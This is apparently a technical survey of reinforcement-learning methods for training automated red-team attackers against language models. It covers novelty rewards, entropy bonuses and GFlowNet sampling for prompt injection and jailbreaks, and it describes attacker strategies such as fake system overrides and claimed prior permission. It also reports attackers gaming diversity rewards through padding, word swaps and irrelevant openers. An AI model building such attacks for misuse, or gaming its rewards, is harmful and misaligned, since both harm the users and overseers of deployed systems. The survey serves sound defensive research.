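
GPT-5.6's robustness doesn't seem to come from refusing more. OpenAI reports that the model's general abilities were unaffected and that it did well on tests for excessive refusal.

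### Do stronger defenders force more varied attacks?

The launch post claims that as the defenders become more robust, GPT-Red has to find "stronger and more diverse attacks". The tests of saved versions support "stronger" well. "More diverse" could mean that the attacker finds more kinds of attack over a whole run or that it uses more kinds at any one time.

An attacker can use more kinds of attack over the whole of training than at any one stage. In the earlier toy example, the defender has four weaknesses. If training repairs the first and then the second, the attacker moves to the third, so it has used three kinds of attack by the end, but it may have used only one at each stage. A stronger defender also leaves fewer kinds of attack that still work, so the final attacker could use fewer kinds than an early one.

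Wallace and colleagues support the first meaning by describing how new kinds of attack appeared as the defender improved. For the second, they say they found strong diversity across attempts when they inspected them qualitatively, even within one scenario. They give examples but don't count strategies or measure the distance between attacks.

The only data reported on the diversity of GPT-Red's attacks come from an early version that trained against nine defenders. Attacks that had succeeded against one defender often failed when tried on the other eight. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

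The attacker may have tailored its attacks to each defender, but imperfect transfer doesn't prove it. If the attacker used the same strategy everywhere and it worked half the time on each defender, an attack that had succeeded once would still fail on its next target half the time. Testing for tailoring requires comparing the transfer rate with how often an attack succeeds again on its original target. All nine defenders were also frozen, so the experiment tests the effect of having different defenders rather than defenders that improve.

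The paper's test sets suggest that a single training run can still produce an attacker with a narrow range of attacks. Three of the six sets used to measure GPT-5.6's resistance to direct injections came from attackers that each specialised in one kind of attack: fake reasoning, system overrides or ambiguous edge cases. Another came from an attacker trained against ten strong defenders. OpenAI made the test broad by combining the output of several attackers, much as Ma and colleagues keep a pool of attackers.

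GPT-Red has a stronger starting model, better tools, more training, more defenders and a much wider range of scenarios than earlier attackers, which makes it harder to tell what causes the variety in its attacks. The scenarios alone would produce some variety, since an instruction hidden in a picture of a receipt can't look like one hidden in a code file. There is no single-defender run with the same computing budget to compare with the full run, so the effect of training against many defenders is unknown.

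*Active Attacks* is a small test of whether changing the defender widens the search. It regularly fine-tunes the defender on the attacks found so far, which lowers the reward for repeating them. Its attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a defender trained to resist the previous best method's attacks, while that method's attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time in the reverse test. *Active Attacks* needed only 6% more computing. This is evidence that training against one defender that improves in stages gives wider coverage. Tava's attacker narrowed despite defender updates, but those updates were small, so the size of each update may matter.

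### Is one strong defender enough?

Several attackers have transferred well without training against a population of defenders like OpenAI's. *Climbing the Hill* trained its attacker only against GPT-5.6-Terra, and the attacker then worked on all six other models tested. It also beat SecOPD, a defence designed to resist adaptive injections, on 49.0% of single attempts and on 87.1% of cases within ten attempts.

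The strength of the defender may matter. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that training against a relatively strong defender produced attacks that worked better on unseen models, which is why its attackers trained against GPT-4.1. These same attackers ended up using only a few framings, so attacks can transfer well while being narrow, as the general attack in the opening example would.

Yu and colleagues trained an attacker only against open-weight models, with a reward for novelty. To test transfer, they used it inside four automated search methods against two frontier models that weren't used in training. It beat the untrained attacker in all eight combinations of method and target. It also beat the attacker from MAGIC, the zero-sum system described earlier, in six combinations, tied with it in one and lost in one. The eight combinations share the same attacker and the same two targets,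 so the eight wins over the untrained attacker are weaker evidence than eight independent wins, which would happen by chance about once in 256 tries.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's finding that an attacker trained on one fixed defender did worse against others. Most of them compare a trained attacker with an untrained one, whereas OpenAI compared two ways of training. Attackers may learn attacks that transfer from training on one defender, but training on many may still work better. Kwon and colleagues support this idea by attributing the strong transfer of a rival attacker, Jailbreak-R1, to its training on diverse defenders. But Jailbreak-R1 also differs from the other attackers in how it was built, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diverse defenders.

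### What GPT-Red still misses

Training against many defenders can't make up for kinds of attack that the attacker rarely practises. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-message attacks and jailbreaks, and they plan to extend all three. Its headline results therefore mainly concern text injections. The Next Web describes it as weak at long exchanges and at hiding instructions in images, and adds that human testers keep finding failures it misses. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-Red, to keep its abilities away from real attackers, so outside researchers can't run it to count its strategies.

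## How can novelty be rewarded, and how do attackers cheat the reward?

Training against many defenders affects variety only indirectly. A more direct method is to reward the attacker for writing attacks that differ from others. In its simplest form, the objective is

maximise over A:  E[ J(x, y) + λN(x) ],  where x ~ A and y ~ D(x)

N(x) is a novelty score for the attack, and the weight λ sets how much success the attacker will give up for a given gain in novelty.

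Four kinds of attack succeed against the earlier toy defender, with probabilities 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Suppose an attack's novelty is the share of recent attacks that belong to other kinds. A kind with success probability p and share q then earns p + λ(1 − q) on average, so it earns less the more the attacker uses it. The attacker stops changing its mix when all the kinds it uses earn the same and no unused kind would earn more.

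| Novelty weight λ | Shares of the four kinds | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 75%, 25%, 0%, 0% | 75% |
| 1 | 53%, 33%, 13%, 0% | 68% |
| 2 | 41%, 31%, 21%, 6% | 61% |

With a weight of 2, the attacker finds all four weaknesses, but its ASR drops by 19 points. The example assumes that the novelty score is based on which kind each attack belongs to, whereas real scores only compare texts.

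### New compared with what?

A novelty score compares each attack with other attacks. If the comparison uses only the current batch, the attacker has to vary its attacks within a batch but can write the same set again in the next one. If it uses the whole training history, repeating old attacks earns less reward, so the attacker has to keep finding new ones. A third option is to give the attacker several attempts at one goal and compare each attempt with the earlier ones.

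How the score combines the comparisons also matters. Suppose the history holds 100 attacks. New attack A copies one of them exactly, so it has a similarity of 1 to that attack and 0.2 to the other 99. New attack B is unlike any of them, with a similarity of 0.25 to all 100. A's average similarity is 0.208, so a score based on the average rates A as more novel. A score based only on the closest match gives A a similarity of 1 and B 0.25, so it rates B as more novel. This is a good reason to compare each attack with the past attacks most similar to it, as DiveR-CT does.

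A novelty reward can measure the similarity between attacks by the word sequences they share or by the distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that an encoder assigns to texts. Word overlap misses paraphrases. Embeddings catch many of them, but they mix together the content of a request and the way it is presented.

### Curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, gave the first full statement of this objective for trained attackers. They point out that neither the success reward nor the KL penalty gives the attacker any reason to look for something new. Their objective, which became the CRT baseline for DiveR-CT, adds three terms to the usual two:

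maximise over A:  E[ J(y) ] − β KL(A, A₀) + λ₀ H(A) + λ₁ E[ N₁(x) ] + λ₂ E[ N₂(x) ]

A₀ is the reference model. H(A) is the attacker's entropy, which is higher when its output is more random. N₁ is minus the overlap in word sequences between the new attack and all earlier ones, and N₂ is minus the similarity of their embeddings. The same attack therefore gets a lower reward each time the attacker generates it.

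The attacker was a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. In the first experiment, it added a few words to the start of a film review, and the defender, another GPT-2, continued the text. A classifier scored the continuation for toxicity. The curiosity-driven attacker drew about as many toxic continuations as an attacker trained for success alone, but its attacks were more varied in wording and meaning. In the second experiment, the defenders were two models trained to follow instructions, one with 7 billion parameters. Here the curiosity-driven attacker was also more successful than the others, perhaps because successful attacks were harder to find, so exploring helped.

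These results count every attack written during training. That measure suits someone who plans to keep all the attacks, but it doesn't show much about how varied the finished attacker is. An attacker that wrote one kind of attack in the first half of training and another in the second half would count as varied, even though it wrote only one kind at a time.

Hong and colleagues also tried simpler ways to make attacks more varied. A stronger KL penalty increased variety but made the attacks less successful, and no setting did well on both. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, from 0.7 to 2.0 added some variety, but much less than the novelty terms did. The entropy term alone slightly increased the spread of embeddings and left word overlap unchanged. Rewarding the attacker for drawing varied answers from the defender didn't work well, because old attacks can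 also draw varied answers. Combining all three added terms produced the most varied attacks.

In the best-known result, the small attacker found 196 prompts that led Llama 2 7B Chat to give answers classified as toxic, although the model had scored 0% on an earlier toxicity test. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the paper's main examples look like mistakes by the classifier. In one, the chatbot politely explains that a language model can't become a doctor, and the classifier gives this answer a 94% probability of being toxic. In another, the chatbot declines to discuss college football on the grounds that the sport is unsafe. Few people would call these odd answers toxic. A novelty reward may make this problem worse, because an attacker that explores widely will find more of the classifier's mistakes.

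### Variety from goals, and then from style

Beutel and colleagues divide the problem in two. First, a language model produces a large and varied set of goals. The attacker then learns to achieve each goal in different ways.

Producing goals is easy because they don't have to work as attacks. For prompt injection, the goals are mild, like the car prize described earlier. For jailbreaks, a language model turned each conversation in an existing red-teaming dataset into a goal and a criterion for success. The researchers call the judge's yes-or-no score for each goal a rule-based reward. The attacker also receives an example attack for each goal, usually an ineffective one, and gets a higher reward if its first attempt stays close to the example. Because the examples differ, this keeps attacks for different goals different from each other.

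An attacker can still use one template for every goal, such as asking for a satirical article on whatever the subject is. To discourage this, the attacker makes five attempts at each goal during training. After each one it learns whether the attack worked and whether it was too similar to earlier ones. From the second attempt on, the reward includes

diversity = 1 − similarity to the closest earlier attempt

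Comparing whole embeddings would give credit for differences in subject matter, which the goals already supply. The researchers therefore remove the part of each embedding that the goals can explain. If φ(x) is the embedding of attack x, and P is the projection onto the space that the batch's example attacks span, then

style(x) = φ(x) − φ(x)P

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, the first for the goal and the second for the style. The projection would turn an attack at (3, 4) into (0, 4), so the comparison would ignore the goal. Real embeddings don't separate the two so neatly, and the example attacks have a style of their own, so the projection also removes some style.

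The full reward is a product:

reward = success × closeness to the example × diversity × length factor

Closeness applies only to the first attempt and diversity only to later ones. The length factor is close to 1 for short attacks and falls to about 0.5 for long ones. Before the final multiplication, the diversity score is rescaled against the rest of the batch, so an attack of average diversity always gets 0.5, and the factor doesn't fall if all the attacks become more alike.

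### What style diversity cost

The defender was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. In the prompt-injection test, attackers trained on web pages and then attacked through the output of other tools, with ten attempts at each new goal. The figures are averages over those attempts, and the ± values show the spread across three training runs.

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success |
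|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.23 | 0.78 | 2% |
| Trained on single attempts | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.56 ± 0.15 | 32% ± 10 |
| Trained on sequences, whole-embedding diversity | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 42% ± 4 |
| Trained on sequences, style diversity | 0.20 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 35% ± 3 |

Among the attackers trained on sequences, switching to the style reward raised style diversity from 0.50 to 0.62 but lowered success from 42% to 35%, a loss of about one success in six. The tradeoff may be worthwhile, but style diversity varied too much for three runs to show how large the gain is. Overall diversity is nearly the same in every row, even though the untrained attacker almost never succeeds. Most of that diversity probably comes from the varied goals.

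The jailbreak test allowed a comparison with older objectives because a general moderation model could judge every attack. The last column shows how often the answer also met the specific goal.

| Attacker | Style diversity | Success | Goal met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.05 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.21 | 69% ± 42 | 1% |
| Goals, single attempts | 0.31 | 89% | 15% |
| Goals, sequences, whole-embedding diversity | 0.38 | 86% | 3% |
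| Goals, sequences, style diversity | 0.48 | 79% ± 13 | 3% |

The new attackers are more varied than the curiosity-driven one and at least as successful on average. The comparison is a little unfair because the curiosity-driven attacker wasn't trained for later attempts. Its success rate was high on the first attempt and fell after that. This version also compared each attack with only the last ten batches instead of the whole history. Its spread of 42 points suggests that at least one run largely failed.

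The last column shows the more serious problem. The attackers were supposed to pursue thousands of different goals, but those trained on sequences achieved the stated goal only 3% of the time. Beutel and colleagues multiply the main parts of the reward, but their success score for jailbreaks averages the moderation and goal scores, so an attacker could earn half of it while ignoring the goal. They observed attackers doing this. For prompt injection, the goal score was the only measure of success, and the problem didn't arise.

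### Cheap ways to look new

The length factor is there because the attacker had learned to increase its diversity score by adding arbitrary text to its attacks.

A simple model shows why padding works so well. Suppose an attack's embedding is the sum of a core with weight a and some padding with weight b, and that the padding is unrelated both to the core and to the padding in other attacks. Two attacks with the same core then have a similarity of

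a² / (a² + b²)

Two copies of the same attack have a similarity of 1 without padding. The similarity falls to 0.5 if the padding weighs as much as the core, and to 0.2 if it weighs twice as much. The attacker can therefore make copies of one attack look as different as needed by adding more padding. Projecting the goal out of the embedding doesn't help, because the padding is unrelated to the goal and remains.

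A length penalty limits padding but doesn't rule it out. In Beutel and colleagues' reward, the penalty can at most halve the product. If padding raises the diversity factor from 0.3 to 0.7, the attacker still gains under the full penalty, because 0.7 × 0.5 is 0.35. Short padding isn't penalized at all. In one of the paper's examples, the style-trained attacker's tenth attempt makes nearly the same request as its first, in slightly different words and with a meaningless exclamation at the end.

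The most systematic evidence of cheating comes from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025). Its attacker, RL-Hammer, is a Llama 3.1 8B model that learns prompt injection through GRPO. Wen and colleagues removed the KL penalty because it limited attack success, and trained against an easy defender and a hard one together so that some attacks would succeed from the start. RL-Hammer reached an attack success rate of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5. It tended to settle on one pattern for every goal, often a fixed opening and ending around the injected request. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could reuse this template without the trained model.

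They then added diversity rewards, one at a time and in one combination. The table shows how similar the resulting attacks were, so lower numbers should mean more variety. BERTScore compares two texts word by word, using embeddings that take context into account. The language-model judge was GPT-4o-mini.

| Diversity reward | Word overlap | Embedding similarity | Similarity according to the judge | ASR |
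|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language-model judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| Word overlap and embedding | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

Every reward improved the measure it targeted, and the ASR never fell below 97%. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found the same strategy throughout. The attacker rewarded for reducing word overlap changed capital letters and swapped words. The one rewarded for spreading out its embeddings began each attack with a different irrelevant question and then made the same request.

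A similarity measure that wasn't used in training can sometimes reveal that the attacker has cheated the reward. With the word-overlap reward, the attacks had almost no phrases in common, yet their embeddings were closer together than before. With the judge's reward, the judge rated the attacks as completely dissimilar, but their embeddings were no further apart. This check fails for the embedding reward, which improved all three measures in the table. GPT-4o-mini rated those attacks as almost completely different, although a person could see at once that only the opening question had changed.

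The high ASR alone doesn't prove cheating. The plain request, with no attack added, already worked 31% of the time, so the defender was easy to break and many different attacks might have worked. Still, a researcher should be suspicious when a diversity reward barely lowers ASR, and should read a sample of the attacks.

Attackers also cheat rewards that don't measure novelty. Nasr and colleagues describe an attacker that scored well against one defence by repeating a string many times, which made the model likely to echo it. Language models in general tend to do this, so the attack revealed almost nothing about the defence.

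Training several attackers may be a simpler way to get real variety. RL-Hammer learned different strategies from different random seeds. One run produced polite, deferential attacks, and another produced blunt orders to abandon the original task. The choice of defender can matter too. *Heads of Security* (2026) prints attacks from two RL-Hammer attackers trained against different defences. One wrote long, repetitive requests, and the other wrote short texts claiming that permission had already been given. This is weak evidence, because the examples cover only two goals and the short attacks failed. Training several narrow attackers also takes several times as much compute as training one.

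### Rewarding randomness instead

*PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker a bonus for keeping its choice of words uncertain (entropy) instead of measuring how attacks differ. The bonus is meant for strong defences, where nearly every attack fails and the attacker would otherwise start repeating its few successes before finding anything that works reliably.

The KL penalty already contains an entropy term, because

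KL(A, A₀) = H(A, A₀) − H(A)

H(A, A₀) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the attacker writes texts that are improbable under the reference model. Penalizing the KL divergence therefore rewards randomness, but it also pulls the attacker back towards a model that was not trained to attack. PISmith keeps the entropy term and drops the cross-entropy term.

Entropy alone would soon produce gibberish, since the most random text is a string of unrelated words. PISmith therefore pays the bonus only while entropy is below a cap of 0.5. The weight of the bonus also depends on the average success rate s:

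weight = 0.001 + 0.009 × (0.5 − s) / 0.5  if s is below 0.5, and 0.001 otherwise

The weight is 0.0082 at a success rate of 10%, and it shrinks as the attacker improves. PISmith also multiplies the advantage of successful attacks by up to five when successes are rare. If one attack in a group of 15 succeeds, ordinary GRPO gives it an advantage of +3.74, which exactly balances the combined negative advantage of the 14 failures. PISmith raises the successful attack's advantage to about +16.7.

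Both parts mattered against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. On average over 13 sets of tasks, single attempts succeeded as follows.

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full PISmith | 87% |
| Without the extra weight on successes | 57% |
| Without the entropy bonus | 9% |
| Ordinary GRPO with a KL penalty | 5% |

The attacker learned only with the entropy bonus. Hong and colleagues also found that a randomness bonus raised success, but only slightly. The effect here is far larger, probably because successes were so scarce.

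These figures measure success, and they give little reason to expect wider coverage. Entropy counts a choice between two synonyms the same way as a choice between two strategies. In most of the experiments, the attacker's instructions also prescribed the strategy, which was to claim that the facts behind the user's task had changed and that the injected task was now an official step. An attacker that follows those instructions can vary its wording widely and still use one kind of attack.

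The extra weight on successes also applies to false ones, so a judge's mistake could have more than four times its usual effect when real successes are rarest. The entropy bonus is harder to cheat than a novelty score because it doesn't depend on comparing texts, but the attacker also has to do much less to earn it.

### An attacker for any goal

Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, tried to get varied attacks mainly by changing the attacker's instructions. At NVIDIA, they trained Qwen3-8B as the attacker on 15 broad goals, such as producing insults or software licence keys. For each goal, a larger model wrote specific examples and ways to disguise the request. Each of the roughly 36,000 training prompts combined a goal, an example and a disguise. A language model judged success using five yes-or-no questions written for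 each goal.

Success on the training goals rose from 34% before training to 85% after. On six unfamiliar goals, mostly about malicious or faulty code, it rose from 21% to 29%, as measured by programs that check for signs of each failure.

Among successful attacks on the same goal, those from the best trained attackers were slightly less diverse on average than those from the untrained model. But the loss was small compared with the collapses described earlier, and the more successful trained attackers also wrote more varied attacks. Much of the variety probably comes from the prompts, which require a different example and disguise each time, so it is limited by the list of disguises.

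The researchers then added a diversity reward. Before training, the model wrote attacks for all the training prompts. During training, it received a higher reward for attacks unlike those initial ones. With Qwen3-8B as the defender and one pass through the data, success fell slightly on the training goals but rose on the unfamiliar goals, and the successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. With Gemma 3 12B as the defender and three passes, training collapsed, and the attacker almost never succeeded, even on its training goals. The researchers call the collapse inexplicable and suggest that other settings might prevent it.

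The size of the rewards is one possible cause. The main text sets the reward for a successful attack at 1.0, but the appendix describing these runs sets it at 0.2. The diversity reward had the same weight as the success reward. If the smaller figure is correct, an attacker could gain more by moving away from the reference attacks than by succeeding. RL-Hammer's developers met a similar problem when they tried a separate bonus for correct formatting. Even when this bonus had a small weight, the attacker learned the format and neglected the attack. But the successful run used the same rewards as the one that collapsed, so reward size can't be the whole explanation.

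Because the reference attacks never change, an attacker could also move away from them once, settle on a single new pattern and keep its full diversity reward. Comparing attacks with a growing history of earlier ones would reduce the reward each time the pattern was repeated. When Padmakumar and colleagues read attacks from the run that worked, they couldn't identify anything that the diversity reward had added.

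In their early experiments, they trained each attacker on a single goal instead of varied goals and used a simple detector as the judge. Cheating was more common than in the later experiments. Some attackers copied the example in their instructions. For malware, the detector checked only whether the answer contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, which earned the full reward whether or not the script was harmful.

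The researchers found no significant cheating after they switched to many goals and judged each with its own questions. They think the detailed prompts and varied judges made it harder to exploit any single shortcut. That is plausible, because a vague request for a script can't satisfy questions about insults or licence keys. But they changed the number of goals and the type of judge at the same time. Training on one goal with a question-based judge would show whether the better judge was enough to prevent cheating without the variety of goals.

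## Can an attacker learn to sample every effective attack instead of the best one?

A novelty reward adds variety to an objective that still asks for the highest average score. Another approach changes the aim itself. The attacker learns to write each attack with a probability proportional to its reward:

A(x) = R(x) / Z

R(x) is the reward for attack x, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible attacks. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. An attack with half the reward of another appears half as often, instead of disappearing.

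The toy defender's four kinds of attack succeed with probability 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. These add up to 1.9, so a proportional attacker uses them 42%, 32%, 21% and 5% of the time. Its ASR is 62%, compared with 80% for an attacker that uses only the first kind. It finds all four weaknesses without a novelty score, but it succeeds with the fourth kind only about once in 190 attempts, because it seldom tries that kind and most of those tries fail. An attacker that split its attempts evenly would succeed with the fourth kind about once in 40 attempts.

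A real attacker chooses among individual texts, so each kind of attack gets the combined probability of all its texts. If the first kind has ten wordings and the second has a thousand, the second gets about 99% of the attempts, even though it works less well. Proportional sampling therefore spreads probability over strategies only if each strategy has a similar number of wordings.

### The KL penalty also has a target distribution

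Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an ideal distribution too. The objective is

Σ A(x)R(x) − β Σ A(x) log( A(x) / A₀(x) )

where A₀ is the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best A in a few steps.

1. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so add a term λ( Σ A(x) − 1 ) to the objective.
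2. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each A(x) is zero: R(x) − β[ log( A(x) / A₀(x) ) + 1 ] + λ = 0.
3. Rearranging gives log A(x) = log A₀(x) + R(x)/β + c, where c is the same for every attack.
4. Taking exponentials gives A(x) = A₀(x) × e^(R(x)/β) / Z, where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that this optimum is unique. If A* is the distribution in step 4, an attacker A falls short of the maximum by exactly β × KL(A, A*), which is zero only when A equals A*.

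The table shows the results of applying both rules to the toy defender, with a reference model that uses each kind equally often. The last column gives the average number of attempts needed for one success with the fourth kind.

| Rule | Shares of the four kinds | ASR | Attempts per success with the fourth kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, β = 0.05 | 98%, 2%, 0%, 0% | 80% | 12 million |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 87%, 12%, 2%, under 0.1% | 77% | 12,700 |
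| KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 53%, 27%, 14%, 5% | 65% | 190 |
| Proportional to success | 42%, 32%, 21%, 5% | 62% | 190 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 33%, 27%, 22%, 17% | 54% | 60 |
| Reference model | 25% each | 48% | 40 |

Lowering β moves the attacker away from the reference model and towards pure reward maximisation. The change is abrupt because the reward is in an exponent. At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 in success multiplies an attack's odds by e², or about 7. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the same formula to whole strategies and calculates when the best one takes nearly all the probability. Its bound implies that a strategy that starts with a 25% share and leads by 0.2 ends with at least 99% if β is below about 0.035.

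### Why practice can be narrower than the formula

The formula describes the best attacker, but a much narrower attacker can score nearly as well. At β = 0.1, the ideal attacker uses the second kind 12% of the time. An attacker that never used it but kept the other three in the same proportions would score only about 0.012 lower on the objective. Such a small loss provides little training signal to correct the omission, even though the attacker is missing a weakness it could exploit six times in ten.

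The direction of the KL divergence explains why the loss is so small. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that the version used in reinforcement learning penalises a model only where the model places probability. The model can therefore ignore a whole region of the target with little penalty. Supervised learning minimises the divergence in the other direction, which becomes infinite if the model gives no probability to something in the target.

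*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* also gives an example of how a weak penalty favours repetition. Three of the five possible outputs are valid. One candidate distribution keeps almost the ideal mix of valid outputs but produces an invalid output 7% of the time. The other puts 88% of its probability on one valid output and produces an invalid output 2% of the time. The repetitive candidate scores higher whenever β is below about 0.06.

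### Generative flow networks

Sinha and colleagues, working on a grid, divided each reward by how often its outcome had appeared. This leads towards sampling outcomes in proportion to their reward, but it requires counting them. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the attacker's own probability for each text.

Their attacker is a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a model that learns to build objects piece by piece, with probabilities proportional to their rewards. One can picture the probability as water that enters at the first word and divides at every choice of the next. Training adjusts the branches until the flow that reaches each finished text matches its reward. The balance condition is

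Z × A(x) = R(x)  for every attack x

Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so training treats Z as one more number to learn. The loss measures how far an attack is from balance:

loss = [ log Z + log A(x) − log R(x) ]²

Suppose the attacker uses the first kind of attack on the toy defender 90% of the time and has learned the correct Z of 1.9. The left side of the condition is then 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, which is more than the reward of 0.8. Training therefore makes the first kind less likely, even though it works best, while GRPO would keep reinforcing it.

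The full method has two stages, and steps 1 to 5 repeat throughout the first.

1. Half the time, the attacker writes a new attack, sometimes with its word choice made more or less random. Otherwise, training takes an old attack from a store.
2. The defender answers each new attack several times, and the judge scores every answer.
3. The reward combines these scores with the attack's probability under the reference model.
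4. Training adjusts the attacker and Z to reduce the loss.
5. New attacks that pass thresholds for both success and fluency go into a dataset.
6. In the second stage, a fresh copy of the original attacker learns to imitate the dataset by supervised learning.

The loss is valid for text from any source, so the store lets the attacker keep learning from a pattern it has almost stopped producing. GRPO's usual form doesn't allow this.

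### What "proportional to reward" means here

The reward in step 3 is not the attack's success rate. It is

R(x) = e^(s/β) × A₀(x)^(1/γ)

where s is the average logarithm of the judge's scores, and β and γ are settings. If every answer to an attack gets the same score p, the first factor is p^(1/β). At β = 0.1 this is p¹⁰, and an attacker that matched it on the toy defender would use the first three kinds 95%, 5% and 0.1% of the time. That is narrower than the KL-penalised optimum at the same β. Averaging logarithms also counts heavily against unreliable attacks. One that scores 0.9 on half its answers and 0.01 on the rest gets the same reward as one that always scores about 0.09.

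The second factor keeps the attacker from writing gibberish, but it can outweigh the first. Lee and colleagues list three attacks that the judge rated as almost certain to succeed. The shortest had a reward more than 10²⁴ times that of either of the others, because the reference model assigns far higher probability to short texts. An attacker that sampled perfectly in proportion to reward would almost never produce the other two.

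The second stage avoids this problem by treating every attack in the dataset equally. It accounted for most of the improvement against defenders with safety training. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of attackers trained against a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, both on that model and on three others not seen in training.

| Attacker | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B |
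|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with examples | 18% | 8% | 20% | 25% |
| Success with a KL penalty | 98% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Success and novelty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet, first stage | 12% | 5% | 13% | 44% |
| GFlowNet, both stages | 85% | 27% | 52% | 67% |

The success-only attacker produced almost the same prompt every time, and that prompt worked on two of the models. The novelty attacker did worse than simple prompting, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well a well-tuned novelty reward could work.

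The finished attacker in the last row imitates everything that passed the thresholds, so it isn't a proportional sampler. A success threshold of 0.5 would remove the toy defender's third and fourth kinds. The first stage is still useful for collecting attacks. Against Llama 2 7B, it gathered 9,021 that passed, while the novelty attacker gathered none.

The second stage took two hours, compared with 42 for the first. To attack a new defender, Lee and colleagues rescored the stored attacks against it and repeated only the second stage. This worked better than using the old attacker unchanged.

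*Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets* (Ozcam, Onen and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to newer models at the Turkish telecoms company Turkcell. The two stages raised the success rate against Gemma 3 4B from 8% to 79%, and the average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. Training with Llama Guard as the judge instead of Qwen's judge made attacks more successful but less varied in Turkish, and had the opposite effect in English.

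An attacker's prompts can have low similarity to each other and still cover few kinds of harm. *Active Attacks* prints three prompts from a GFlowNet attacker that all ask, in different words, where somebody lives. The paper therefore also compares attacks by harm category. GFlowNet attacks looked fairly varied by embedding distance but much less varied by category. The paper attributes this to the attackers repeatedly finding variants of easy attacks and rarely reaching harder ones.

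### Making the balance more stable

Kwon and colleagues trace much of this narrowing to unstable training, and their Stable-GFlowNet addresses three causes.

The first is the learned Z. If the estimate is too low, every attack the attacker samples looks underused, so an update makes it more likely whether or not it deserves to be. Kwon and colleagues remove Z by comparing attacks in pairs:

loss = [ log( A(x₁) / A(x₂) ) − log( R(x₁) / R(x₂) ) ]²

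Against the toy defender, the first kind of attack gets twice the reward of the third, so the loss for this pair is zero only when the attacker uses the first kind twice as often. If the loss is zero for every pair, all the probabilities are proportional to the rewards, which is the same target as before.

The second cause is noise, since the same attack can get different answers and different scores. Stable-GFlowNet ignores pairs whose rewards differ by less than a factor of about 1.6. In the toy example, it would never compare the first kind with the second, but it would still compare each of them with the fourth, and those comparisons are enough to determine the right proportions.

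The third cause is gibberish, which the judge often gives a score of 0.2 or 0.3. These scores stop mattering to a maximising attacker once it has found something better, but a proportional attacker still has to sample gibberish in proportion to its score. Suppose there are 1,000 real attacks that score 0.9 and a million gibberish texts that score 0.2. The gibberish accounts for more than 99% of the total reward, so a perfect proportional sampler would write gibberish more than 99% of the time.

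Multiplying the reward by the reference model's probability suppresses gibberish but keeps the attacker close to that model. Stable-GFlowNet instead averages the log-probabilities of the seven least probable tokens in each attack and removes the reward if the average is below a threshold. An attack can therefore contain a few rare words, such as names, without penalty.

Kwon and colleagues used each method to generate 1,024 attacks on a small Qwen model. They then grouped similar successful attacks and counted the groups.

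| Attacker | ASR | Groups of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 92% | 3 |
| Success and novelty | 37% | 4 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7% | 75 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The baseline GFlowNet uses the original loss and a store of old attacks, and it may lack the supervised second stage that helped Lee and colleagues' attacker so much. The gain over this baseline is still large, but most of it doesn't come from the pairwise loss. The next table shows the number of groups for each loss under different ways of discouraging gibberish.

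| Protection against gibberish | Original loss | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply by the reference probability | 14 | 20 |
| Threshold on the whole text's probability | 65 | 78 |
| Threshold on the seven least probable tokens | 67 | 108 |

With the original loss, the new filter alone raises the count from 14 to 67. Switching to the pairwise loss raises it to 108, and ignoring noisy pairs raises it to 121. That last gain is hard to distinguish from chance, because the same complete method averaged 134 in the main test. Pairs also aren't essential for removing Z, since two simpler losses, which compare each attack with the batch's mean or median, reached 106 and 110. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that pairs are valuable because they let noisy comparisons be discarded. Discarding them also raised the ASR from 83% to 92%.

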